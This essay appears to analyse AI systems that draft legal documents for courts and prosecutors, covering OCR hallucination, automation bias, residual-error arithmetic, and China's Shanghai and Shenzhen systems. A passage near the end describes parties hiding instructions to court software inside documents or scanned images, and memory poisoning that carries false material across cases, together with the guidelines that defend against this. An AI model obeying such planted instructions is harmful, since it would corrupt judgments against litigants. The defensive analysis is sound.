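# AI that drafts and proofreads legal documents for courts, prosecutors and police: reliability, accountability and automation bias

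## What these systems do and what human review is meant to catch

Courts, prosecutors and police forces now use software to draft the documents they issue. The software uses the papers in a case file to produce a charge, a police report or a judgment. An official then reads the result, corrects it and signs it. Proofreading software only checks finished documents for errors, ranging from misspelt names and wrong citations to mistakes in applying the law.

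Lawyers have had tools that assemble documents from questionnaires since the 1980s. An American service, LawHelp Interactive, has used them to deliver over a million free document packages a year (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026, *In With the Old*). Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write by predicting likely continuations, are newer. They can produce long passages of fact and argument that a questionnaire cannot. Chinese courts already have software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025, *JudgeGPT*).

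These arrangements rely mainly on human review, the check an official makes before signing. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI while working at one of the state's appellate courts, and found that they treat careful human review as sufficient protection. Whether it is sufficient depends on what kinds of error reach the reviewer.

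### One theft, from scan to signature

In an invented case, Martin Keller takes a phone from a coat in a café. His cousin Jonas Keller sits at the same table and later gives a witness statement. The owner puts the phone's value at 650 euros on the police form, then strikes that out and writes 480. Martin brings the phone back the next morning. In this invented jurisdiction, stealing anything worth more than 500 euros is a more serious offence.

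The file arrives as scanned pages, which text recognition software converts to text. Older programs mostly misread characters, so 480 might become 430. Newer ones use vision-language models, which are LLMs that also take images as input. These make fewer mistakes of that sort but also some more serious ones. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested both kinds on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong, against 5.74% for the best older program. But the vision-language models also added people to lists of names, swapped one person for another in legible passages, and filled unreadable patches with plausible words, even when instructed to mark them as illegible. Invented output presented as fact is called hallucination. A reader will notice the error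 in "Kel1er", but nothing in a clean sentence shows that a name is wrong.

The struck-out price causes trouble even when the software recognizes every character correctly. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which a 90-day deadline is struck out and a 60-day one is written beside it. The software dropped the line and kept both numbers, and the LLM that worked from the text attributed the inconsistency to "drafting errors" in the contract. Across ten recognition systems, documents whose formatting carries meaning scored 82.9% for recognition but only 52.8% for the accuracy of answers drawn from the text. The Keller file now contains "650 480 euros", and a later step has to choose between the two prices.

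That step is extraction, in which software pulls out people, dates and amounts. It may store them in a knowledge graph, which records facts as labelled links between entities, such as "defendant – took – phone". China's criminal justice system already has software that builds such graphs from case files. The hard part is working out whom each name or label refers to. In *LINK-KG*, Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera (2025) built graphs from American court documents on human smuggling, where "the driver" can be a defendant in one sentence and a patrol agent in another. Their method keeps a running list of who each label refers to. It cut duplicate entries by 45% compared with earlier methods, but some remained. If a file mentions two Kellers, the software may merge them into one man or wrongly record that Jonas took the phone. Later steps then use the false link, and finding the error means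 going back to the original page.

The system next searches for statutes and similar cases. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an LLM then writes from the search results rather than from its training alone. The search can return a repealed version of the theft provision, or the graver offence because the amount was recorded as 650, or it can miss the one precedent that binds the court. Similar wording is also a poor guide to outcome. *Enhancing legal document building with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Buffa, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates JusBuild, a prototype for Italian judges, on a case in which the judge's reasoning rejects a claim of unfair competition. The second-closest ruling it returned came from a trade mark dispute in which the court had granted the plaintiff's application.

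The LLM now writes the draft. It can repeat the 650 euros, name the wrong cousin as the offender or cite a case that does not exist. It can invent a previous conviction for Martin because such texts often contain one. It can also leave out that he returned the phone, which might have lowered his sentence. In the JusBuild example, one generated ruling ended by calling the outcome unclear, although the prompt included the judge's reasoning that the complaint was unfounded. Buffa and colleagues also note that the generated rulings lacked references to established case law.

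Proofreading software then checks the text. It can compare names and look up citations, but it can also introduce errors, for instance by "correcting" Jonas to Martin throughout. It has much more trouble detecting missing facts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Litvak tested psychology papers rather than judgments and did not count false alarms, but the omission of the returned phone is the same type of error.

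Last, the judge signs. The error available at this point is to certify a check that was thin or never took place.

### Filling a template and writing freely

The same chain can feed two quite different ways of writing. One is a template, which has fixed wording with slots to fill. Its most common error is a wrong value in the right slot, such as an incorrect amount in "goods worth 650 euros". It can also include a standard paragraph that belongs to another type of case. The reviewer has a short list of things to compare with the file. A template cannot generate a fictitious precedent, because it does not compose new text.

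An LLM that drafts freely can insert any of those wrong values, or invent material, anywhere in the document. The reviewer no longer has a list of slots to check, because any sentence could contain an error.

Lauritsen and Westermann see the two methods as complements, because assembly programs produce well-formed court forms but help little with long narrative, while the reverse is true of LLMs. Their own small test suggests that combining them needs care. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, five defective texts for each of three document types and had it ask for the missing information and then write a corrected version. All five letters to a landlord met the instructions, as did four of the five sale contracts. Only one of the five employment contracts did, and for these a template prescribed the exact wording. None of the fifteen texts contained an invented fact, by a definition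 of invention they call relatively generous. Fifteen simulated documents are weak evidence about courts, but giving an LLM a template clearly does not make its output as reliable as the template.

JusBuild divides the work by section. Software can fill in the sections on the court, the background and the parties' claims from the electronic file. The judge writes the reasoning alone, and the LLM offers text only for the final ruling, where the language is most conventional.

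### Why a reviewer misses an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it omits, when other available information would show the error. A judge who sees 480 on the police form and still signs for 650 shows automation bias. This would not be automation bias if the judge's screen had never displayed the form, because the judge would have lacked the information. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes a similar notion from the European Union's AI Act, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

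Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts the machine's mistake, as with the 650 euros. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the draft leaves out the returned phone, and a judge who would have mentioned it when writing from scratch does not notice the omission.

Williams applies the same two words to the draft itself, arguing that a reviewer can look up a fabricated citation but can find a missing fact only by redoing the work, because nothing in a text points to what is absent. This slightly overstates the difficulty. With a checklist for theft cases that included whether the owner got the property back, a reviewer would find the omission in the Keller draft without rewriting it. People also don't always do worse on omissions than on factual errors. In an experiment cited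 by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and roughly the same share of factual errors.

Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or draft on a later judgment, whether or not a machine produced it. A prosecutor's sentencing request can anchor a judge as well as a program can. Psychologists often measure it as the weight of advice:

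weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose a judge has four months in mind for Martin Keller, the software proposes ten, and the judge settles on seven. The weight given to the software's proposal is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4), or 0.5. The judge may still have checked every fact in the draft, and seven months is not necessarily wrong, because moving halfway towards sound, independent advice can be rational.

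Lack of time is a more obvious reason that reviewers miss errors. A judge with four minutes per file will not open the police form, and would overlook a clerk's mistake as easily as a program's. Lack of time also interacts with automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images came with a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and strengthened the experts' anchoring on the AI's estimate. More time would therefore help but would not eliminate the bias. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people over-rely on a machine's recommendation less when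 they decide before seeing it, but a judge who does this loses some of the time the AI saves.

### The arithmetic of residual error

The catch rate is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Residual error is what remains in the signed document after human review. If each flawed draft contains one error and the reviewer adds none, then

residual error = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

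All the figures in this table are invented.

| Flawed drafts | Catch rate | Flawed after review | Per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 6% | 60 |
| 5% | 70% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% | 45 |
| 10% | 30% | 7% | 70 |

A drafter four times as accurate should cut the flawed judgments from 60 to 15. If reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of the errors, the number falls only to 45, and most of the gain is lost. A drafter only twice as accurate can leave the court with more flawed judgments than before, as the last row shows. Drafts with several errors are even harder to correct fully. If reviewers have a 70% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, they catch all three errors in a draft only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

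*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that the catch rate can fall as the drafter improves even when the reviewer is sensible, so complacency is not the only possible explanation. Lijo, an independent researcher, uses the same relation and adds a model of checking. The chance of finding an existing error after V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. An error that escapes adds c minutes of work later, and an error found in time takes R minutes to repair. A reviewer who knows the true error rate and wants to minimise total minutes then checks until the share of all documents that are flawed and get through falls to κ ÷ (c − R).

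With Lijo's illustrative values (κ = 5, c = 600, R = 10), that floor is 0.85%. If 20% of drafts are flawed, the formula gives about 16 minutes of checking and a catch rate of 96%. If 5% are flawed, it gives 9 minutes and 83%. Both cases leave 0.85% of documents flawed, so the better drafter saves about seven minutes of checking but does not improve the final documents. Quality improves only when the drafter's error rate falls below the floor, at which point the reviewer stops checking altogether.

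Reviewers miss more errors when they trust the drafter too much. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes that a drafter with a 20% error rate errs only 2% of the time will check for about four minutes and let 8.5% through, ten times the floor. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, which Lijo's model leaves out, so highly accurate output can take more effort to verify.

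The model also assumes that the reviewer gives full weight to the later consequences of a missed error, but in a criminal court much of the harm falls on the defendant. A judge who considers only the court's time will stop checking sooner, which raises the floor. The residual-error formula also ignores severity, so a misspelt street name and the conviction of the wrong person each count as one error. Williams wants failures graded by frequency, severity and likelihood of being caught, but finds no body of evidence on all three for legal AI.

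### Who is responsible for the 650 euros

Suppose the judge signs a judgment convicting Martin Keller of the more serious offence. Legal responsibility lies with whoever signed, in this case the judge. Causal responsibility lies mainly with the software. The recognition program missed the line through the old price, the extraction step extracted the wrong number, and the LLM used it in a paragraph. Practical control lies with whoever could have caught the error. That might be a clerk with the paper form, or the judge if the screen links each amount to its source page. It might be only the vendor, who could have made the program flag any field with two candidate values.

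The person or body that signs a legal document is usually accountable for it, which means having to explain it and bear the consequences of its errors. Buffa and colleagues treat the judge as sole author. The New York guidance that Williams examined lets a judge delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. This makes sense because the defendant needs someone who can give reasons and whose decision a higher court can reverse. Using a second program to check the first does not remove that need because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, somebody then has to verify the second program's work.

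A signature rule gives the signer no extra control over the tool. Williams objects that the rules leave evaluation of these tools to the people least able to do it, with legal aid programmes told to track their own error rates and judges left to improvise tests. An appeal court can correct Martin Keller's conviction, but that won't stop the recognition program from dropping the line through another struck-out price.

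## Knowledge graphs built from case files in China's criminal justice system

Police, prosecutors and courts in Shanghai share a system that performs most of the steps in the Keller example. It reads scanned papers, extracts facts, compares pieces of evidence, finds similar cases, suggests sentences and generates documents. It is usually called the 206 system, after a project that senior Communist Party officials gave the Shanghai High People's Court on 6 February 2017. The court developed it with the city's police and prosecutors and the Chinese technology company iFlytek, and began a trial run that May.

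### What the 206 system does with a file

Cui Yadong, then president of the court, described the design in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (2017). After text recognition, the software identifies people and other entities, works out how they relate and extracts the legally important facts. These steps produce a knowledge graph. In an interview with Wang (2019) for *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice*, Ma Changshan, a law professor who has studied the system, listed those facts as time, place, people, behaviour and consequences.

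The system checks case files against lists of required evidence. Officials wrote these lists for 18 offences, with separate lists for each stage from opening a case to trial. According to China Daily's *Technology in the interest of justice* (2017), they drew on 591 Shanghai cases from the previous five years for homicide, and the software shows a "red light" when officials mishandle a case. The system also compares items of evidence with one another. Ma explained that it can point out contradictions between a suspect's confessions.

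*China*, a country profile from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, recounts a Shanghai police officer's claim in 2019 that the software made it impossible to create false evidence or leave evidence out. This can't be right, because software can check that a statement is in the file and agrees with the others, but a false statement can pass both checks. An officer who invents three matching statements would trigger fewer warnings than an honest officer whose three witnesses remember a theft differently.

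The system relies on past judgments to find similar cases and suggest sentences. Its output is therefore an estimate of what courts have usually done in such cases, which may differ from what they should do in a particular one. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026), which used data from Shanghai's prosecutors, found that the system considers over 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven him.

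Cui also lists document generation among the functions. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes in more detail a separate system in Jiangsu province that generates interrogation outlines, case review reports, indictments and sentencing recommendations. Shanghai's prosecutors want similar functions in a language model system. Their tender for a 2026 upgrade, *Procurement Requirements for the Procuratorial Language Model Subsystem*, covers 12 offences, including theft, and over 20 million pages of old case files. The system should generate at least 1,000 documents a month, and at least 90% of its answers should be accurate, but these are targets for a supplier rather than results.

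The use of the 206 system is better documented than its accuracy. By April 2019 it had helped to handle over 31,000 criminal cases, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019). The Blavatnik School reports that the system has reached its fourth version and that other provinces have adopted similar iFlytek systems. The case count doesn't measure how many real flaws the system found or how many false alarms it raised. Cui's claim that it helps prevent wrongful convictions is not independent evidence, because his court built the system. Wu and Lin's *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), a longer study of the same system, lists the accuracy of its output among the unsolved problems.

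### From case facts to a statute

*Leverage Knowledge Graph and Large Language Model for Law Article Recommendation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a research prototype, the Case-Enhanced Law Article Knowledge Graph, built to find the article of China's Criminal Law that fits a set of facts. The prototype is separate from the 206 system, but it shows in more detail how such a graph works, and its code and data are public.

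The graph has nodes for all 452 articles of the Criminal Law and for 3,405 short phrases of "key information", such as "multiple thefts". It also has nodes for 997 decided cases, with their dates, charges and facts. Three types of link connect articles to their key phrases, cases to the articles the court applied, and cases to the phrases that match their facts.

An LLM builds most of the graph. It extracts the key phrases from each article and the facts from each judgment, and legal experts check both. The LLM then chooses up to five phrases for each case from the existing list. The program discards any answer that does not exactly match a phrase on the list, so the LLM cannot add an invented concept at this step. It can still choose the wrong phrase or miss the right one.

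To make the graph searchable, the researchers represent each node as a list of 16 numbers. They set these numbers by training a neural network to distinguish real links from an equal number of false ones. They then measure the similarity of two nodes by the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

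For a new case, the LLM first picks up to eight key phrases. The program collects every article with a link to one of them and gives each article a score:

score of an article = sum of its cosine similarities to the chosen phrases

The LLM receives the five highest-scoring articles, together with earlier cases in which courts applied them. It must choose one of the five or answer that none fits. In the researchers' example, a village official accepted 72,500 yuan in bribes. The LLM picked the phrases "accepting bribes", "abuse of power" and "bribery", and then chose Article 385, which the court had also applied.

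The researchers tested the method on 173 cases and compared it with several alternatives. The last column converts their accuracy figures into numbers of cases.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 173 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older text classifier | 0.289 | 50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.549 | 95 |
| GPT-4 with a general-purpose graph method | 0.179 | 31 |
| GPT-4 with the best general-purpose search method | 0.636 | 110 |
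| GPT-4 with the new graph, statutes only | 0.676 | 117 |
| GPT-4 with the new graph, statutes and cases | 0.694 | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 0.619 | 107 |
| Llama 3.1 with the new graph, statutes and cases | 0.786 | 136 |

The new graph clearly helped both LLMs. How the researchers built it mattered a great deal, since the general-purpose graph led to far worse results than no graph. Even with the new graph, GPT-4 chose the wrong article in 53 of the 173 cases. Both LLMs are now old, and newer ones may do better.

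The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Because the LLM has to choose from real articles, it can no longer cite one that does not exist, an error a reviewer could catch by looking up the article. A wrong answer is now a real article with an explanation of why it supposedly applies. If the correct article is not among the five candidates, the LLM can't choose it.

The test was also easier than real casework in two ways. First, the facts came from published judgments, so a court had already decided whom to believe and what the stolen goods were worth, whereas a police file still contains conflicting accounts. Second, the system returned only one article per case. The 997 cases in the graph have 4,118 links to applicable articles, or about four each, so even a correct answer can omit most of the articles that apply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that extraction errors remain in the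 graph as missing or wrong links. They rely on experts to correct these over time, but leave it to future research to measure how well this works.

Zhang (2025), in *JurisGraph Insight Engine 1.0v*, reports a higher accuracy of 95% on a different task. The system combines an LLM with a graph of 483 offences to answer legal questions, mainly for the public, so its score does not measure how well a graph finds the right article for a case file.

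### The Pudong charging tool

The best-known accuracy claim is about a tool that proposes criminal charges, built and tested by the prosecution office of Pudong, a district of Shanghai. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported on it in 2021 in *Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor' that can press its own charges*. The researchers said it could identify the charge from a verbal description of the case with over 97% accuracy. Their paper claimed that it could "replace prosecutors in the decision-making process to a certain extent".

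The tool covered eight offences, which Latin Times lists as theft, gambling, dangerous driving, deliberately injuring someone, obstructing officials at work, fraud, credit card fraud, and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a public-order offence. The Decoder describes the tool as an extension of the 206 system. It had only eight possible answers, so its task was much easier than that of Chen and colleagues' prototype, which was tested on cases involving 85 articles.

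The 97% figure comes from the tool's developers, and its meaning depends on the mix of offences in the test data. If 60 out of 100 test cases were dangerous driving, a program that always answered "dangerous driving" would score 60%. Similarly, in the test by Chen and colleagues, BERT gave almost every case the most common article and still got 50 right. A useful report of the Pudong test would therefore give the number of cases and the accuracy for each offence.

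A prosecutor who has decided to charge theft will write a case summary that mentions a taking, an owner and a value, and leaves out details that don't fit that charge. Software that labels the case "theft" from this summary has recovered the prosecutor's decision from the prosecutor's wording, without testing it against the evidence.

A perfect score on past charges would not show that the charges were right. If prosecutors have often charged "picking quarrels" in cases that deserved no charge, a tool gains points for repeating those charges and loses points for giving a different answer. A set of cases that ended in a charge also contains few examples of the most important alternative, dropping the case. A better test would compare the tool's answers with those of several experienced lawyers who had the full evidence, did not know the original charge and could answer "no charge". It would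 include cases that ended in acquittal or that prosecutors abandoned.

### How one wrong amount travels

Suppose Martin Keller's file passes through a chain of such tools, and the first one records the value of the phone as 650 euros instead of 480. The charging tool receives a description of a 650-euro theft and proposes the more serious offence. It has classified the description correctly, so a test of this step alone would find no error. The search for similar cases then returns other thefts above the 500-euro limit, and the predicted sentence is based on the punishments in those cases. The drafting software repeats the wrong value in the review report, the indictment and the sentencing recommendation.

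The value, charge, precedents and sentence in the finished case all come from one misread form. Because they fit together, they look to a prosecutor like four separate pieces of support.

This kind of error is also easy to miss because a single article of Chinese law can contain several sentence ranges. Article 264 of the Criminal Law, which covers theft, sets heavier ranges for larger amounts. A wrong value can therefore change the range while the article remains correct. Such a case would count as a success under the accuracy measure that Chen and colleagues used.

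The risk of error also grows with the number of facts a document depends on. The Shanghai prosecutors' tender sets a minimum accuracy of 85% for the processed data that will support the search for similar cases and the sentencing aid, but does not define what counts as one item. If a charge depended on five facts, each with an independent 85% chance of being correct, all five would be correct only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ = 0.44).

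The same tender includes sensible safeguards. The software should flag contradictions about property, which could reveal the two prices in the Keller file if the extraction step kept both. It should also link each conclusion to the exact place in the file that supports it, and a prosecutor has to confirm the conclusion. But if the prosecutor edits the text, the link stops working until the software analyses the material again. A prosecutor would therefore keep the link to the police form by accepting 650 but lose it by correcting the figure to 480.

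Another planned function compares the police's recommendation to prosecute, the indictment and the judgment, and highlights differences between them. This will find a number that someone mistyped when copying it from one document to the next, but not one that was wrong from the start, because all three documents will contain the same error.

Shanghai's courts are meanwhile connecting their software to the other agencies' systems. *Procurement Requirements for Shanghai's "Digital Politics and Law" (Court) Subsystem* provides for the electronic exchange of whole case packages, with a check that each package arrives intact. A value that was already wrong when sent would pass this check. A clerk who had to retype it from the paper form might have noticed the crossed-out price.

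### Sentence predictions in plea negotiations

A wrong prediction can affect the outcome before any judge sees the case. Since 2018, Chinese prosecutors have had to recommend a sentence whenever a suspect admits guilt and accepts punishment. Under Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law, the court should generally adopt both the charge and the recommended sentence, with some exceptions. In *On Repealing the "Generally Should Adopt" Clause* (2025), Sun Changyong argues that this rule breaches the separation between prosecuting and judging. According to Wu and Lin, 87% of criminal cases follow the plea procedure.

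Wu and Lin report that prosecutors may show defendants the software's prediction during plea negotiations. In their example, a prosecutor tells a defendant that the AI system predicts a sentence of three to five years, and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. They give no figure for how often this happens.

If the correct range were one to two years but a wrong value produced a range of three to five, an offer of three years would look like a discount of up to two years, even though it was a year above the correct maximum. A defence lawyer would have trouble discovering the error. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that prosecutors are using it, while the companies that supply such software treat its workings as trade secrets. Many defendants also have little bargaining power. Chen Ruihua (2025) observes in *On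 Making Sentencing Negotiation Substantive* that they can often only accept or refuse a sentence the prosecutor has set alone.

Wu and Lin found that judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the software's help and 65.6% of those made without it. The software may improve recommendations, but prosecutors may also have used it more often in simple cases, and Article 201 pushes judges to accept recommendations whatever their quality. Judges can also consult the 206 system's sentence suggestions. If a prosecutor and a judge look at the same prediction, their agreement is weak evidence that the sentence is right.

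Prosecutors in the study found it very hard to depart from a recommendation once they had seen it, an example of the anchoring described earlier. Wu and Lin also warn that officials can blame the algorithm or its developer when a sentence turns out to be wrong. Formally, the prosecutor and the judge remain responsible, and China's top court confirmed in 2022 that AI may not replace a judge's discretion. But a prediction that a prosecutor shows on a screen during a negotiation may never enter the file, in which case neither the judge nor a higher court can review it.

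The prosecutor who uses the figure to obtain a plea is the obvious person to answer for it, as for anything else a prosecutor tells a defendant. To make that possible, the file would have to contain the prediction, the facts it used and the cases the software treated as similar. The supplier could provide all of this without revealing its algorithm. Martin Keller can see that one of the model's 50 variables gives the wrong price for the phone, even though he can't judge whether the model weighs them properly.

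### Consistency, caseload and gaps in evidence

Defenders of these systems point to the faults of officials who work without them. Cui argues that officials apply the same law differently, so similar cases end in different judgments, and that software without desires or emotions can reduce arbitrariness and favouritism. This is a serious argument, because defendants do not benefit when their sentences depend on which prosecutor gets the file.

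Wu and Lin point out that consistency with past cases also preserves whatever was wrong with them. Sun cites the constitutional principle that police, prosecutors and courts should restrain one another as well as cooperate. They can restrain one another only if they can reach different conclusions, which becomes less likely when all three share one system and start from the same extracted facts.

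China's Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) reported that prosecutors charged 1.404 million people in 2025, even after a 13.9% fall from the year before. Guo and Yang describe understaffed courts that spend much of their time on repetitive work. In Wu and Lin's data, cases took 23% less time when officials used the 206 system. As with the acceptance rates, some of this difference may reflect which cases officials chose to use it for. The time saved would improve accuracy most if officials spent part of it opening the original documents.

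The best argument for the 206 system is that it can find gaps in the evidence early. According to a second China Daily report from July 2017, one of its original aims was to find flaws and contradictions in time and alert the officials handling the case. If the software flags at the arrest stage that the file contains no valuation of the stolen phone, the police can still get one. They can also ask the café for its camera footage, which may no longer exist by the trial. Comparing a file with a list of required evidence is also a much simpler task for software than predicting a sentence. Prosecutors could give these lists to defence lawyers, who would then know which documents to ask for.

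## Draft judgments in the Shenzhen courts

Shanghai's 206 system began by checking evidence in criminal files. The Intermediate People's Court of Shenzhen, a southern city of 17 million people, built a system that also writes the judgment, in criminal, civil and administrative cases. The court began working with LLMs in 2023 and launched the system in June 2024. The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), a partner of the court, reports in *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* that the system has assisted in over 600,000 cases.

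### From case file to draft

The software supports four stages of a case: filing, reading the file, the hearing and drafting. *Shenzhen's Use of AI to Assist Government Work*, a fact sheet from Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025), counts 85 procedures across these stages and describes the main ones. When a claim comes in, the software checks whether it meets the requirements for registration. It then converts the documents in the file into structured data, which shortens the judge's reading. Before the hearing, it analyses the case, lists relevant rules and drafts an outline for the session.

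During the hearing, the software records the parties' statements and flags points that remain unclear. In Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, senior judge Fu Luqi recalls a long-running loan dispute in which it flagged inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates. She questioned the parties about them and resolved the dispute in a single hearing.

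Before a judgment is drafted, the software flags doubtful information, and the judge settles those points, confirms the key facts and decides the outcome. The model then writes a judgment that reaches this outcome. For the reasoning, it draws on its analysis of the facts and disputed issues, and on precedents from a database of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court. The document follows the SPC's templates, but the model composes part of the text freely, including the reasoning, which the Italian prototype JusBuild leaves entirely to the judge. The software proofreads the draft before the judge reviews and edits it.

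Accounts differ on which model drafts the judgments. The Blavatnik School reports that version 1.0 ran on the SPC's own model. But Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, dates the SPC's first proprietary LLM, Faxin, to November 2024, five months after Shenzhen's launch. The court may have used an early version of Faxin or switched models later. By 2026 it had rebuilt the system as a set of cooperating agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. An error rate measured on one of these versions would not apply to the others.

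### Good reasons for a wrong decision

Liu and Li (2025) found in *How do judges use large language models?* that Shenzhen's judges regularly use the system in the same sequence. The judge makes an initial decision, the LLM generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Liu and Li argue that this can amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed.

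That differs from automation bias, in which a judge defers to a machine and gives up her own view or never forms one. In Liu and Li's sequence, the judge forms a view first, and the machine then gives her better arguments for it.

Suppose a woman sues her former business partner to recover a loan of 100,000 yuan. His bank statement shows that he later paid her 30,000, which he calls a repayment and she says settled a different debt. The judge finds the lender more believable and orders a draft that awards the full sum. The model writes that the transfer carried no note linking it to the loan and that the borrower has not proved his account. Both points are accurate and the reasoning reads well. If the judge had written the reasoning herself, she would have had to explain what the 30,000 yuan was for, and might have noticed that the lender never produced evidence of another debt.

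Ordinary proofreading would not help here, because every fact and citation in the draft can be correct while the outcome, which came from the reviewer, is wrong. The formula for residual error would also give a misleadingly good result.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose a judge decides 744 cases a year and her first view is wrong in 5% of them, or about 37. If writing the reasons herself would change her mind in a fifth of these, about 30 wrong decisions would remain. If reading a finished draft would change her mind in only one in twenty, about 35 would remain. Using the software would then add about five wrong judgments a year, even if the software made no errors itself.

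Older experiments support the argument. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports three studies with serving Chinese judges. In the first, Liu exposed judges to something that gave them negative feelings towards a defendant. Those who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided straight away. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect. In the third study, judges delegated the writing of reasons, as some judges do to law clerks, and this reinforced their biases.

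These studies did not involve LLMs, and they suggest that the problem is delegation rather than machines. A judge whose clerk already writes her reasons may lose little by switching to software. But a clerk who cannot reconcile the evidence with the result can tell the judge. Drafting software will flag such a conflict only if its designers build in that function.

Liu and Li tested the argument in an experiment with real judges. In their abstract, they describe the result as "mixed evidence" but do not give the number of judges, the task or the size of any effect. Entrenchment is therefore a plausible risk of LLM drafts, but not an established effect. Reading a draft could also have the opposite effect, since people sometimes spot weak arguments more easily in text they did not write.

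Liu's study with Li is not fully independent, because he has ties to the institutions behind the system, although its main argument is unflattering to the court. He founded the legal data group at SRIBD, according to the University of Hong Kong's profile *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*, and later helped write the guidelines on AI agents that SRIBD published with the court.

### Whether the judge really decides first

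Liu and Li expect the sequence to stay the same however good the models become, because judges, not machines, are ultimately accountable. This seems too confident. Accountability gives a judge a good reason to decide for herself, but she is just as accountable if she skips that step and signs the machine's conclusion.

The technology can already work in the opposite order. *JUSTICE* (2026) presents a method for drafting Chinese judgments in which the software retrieves statutes and precedents, one LLM forms a preliminary conclusion, and another writes the document. *JUSTICE* calls the preliminary conclusion the "Pre-Judge" phase and describes its absence as the main weakness of simpler drafting systems. This makes sense from an engineering point of view, because a program that has to produce a complete judgment needs to get an outcome from somewhere.

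The full text of the Shenzhen guidelines, which the court, SRIBD, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong issued in May 2026, warns that a judge might simply order the software to "generate the judgment", skipping the fact-finding and legal reasoning. The guidelines prohibit recommended rulings and one-click conclusions, and say the software should intercept requests for them. They also require a person to confirm each key decision in any automated chain of tasks. In his March 2026 work report, the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, gave a similar warning about relying on algorithms, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

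Even when a judge follows these rules, the software has organised the file, analysed the dispute and suggested questions before she chooses an outcome. If it omits the 30,000-yuan transfer when processing the bank statement, she may rule for the lender without knowing that the payment exists. The model then writes convincing reasons for a decision based on its own omission. In such a case, automation bias and entrenchment can combine, and a record showing that the judge decided first would be accurate but offer little reassurance.

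The guidelines also cover deliberate manipulation. A party could hide instructions to the software in a document, even inside a scanned image, or submit arguments that cite statutes and cases an AI invented. An agent with long-term memory could then carry the false material from one case into the next. Under the guidelines, agents should in principle not receive raw court documents. Software must first extract the relevant information in structured form. Legal knowledge must come from verified databases, and the system must separate its memory by case and clear it after each task.

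These precautions against hidden commands are sensible, but they make the extraction step even more important. During extraction, software can lose the strikethrough on an old price or a payment on a bank statement, and an agent that receives only the extracted data cannot detect the omission.

To counter entrenchment, the model could write the best argument for the losing side before the judge signs. In the loan dispute, that argument would probably include the fact that nothing in the file supports the lender's story about another debt. Reading it would take the judge a few more minutes. The court would also have to decide whether the argument counts as a recommended ruling, which the guidelines prohibit.

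### What the courts' figures measure

Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average in Guangdong province. In *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, Zheng reports these figures from the court and a plan to introduce the system in dozens more cities. According to Newsgd, preparing a document now takes under five minutes instead of an hour. According to the Hong Kong fact sheet, the system had helped draft 160,000 judgments by March 2025, shortening the average case by 38 days and reducing the appeal rate by 24%.

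None of these results had a control group, and the court that built the system reported the main ones. They may be accurate, but several show less than they seem to.

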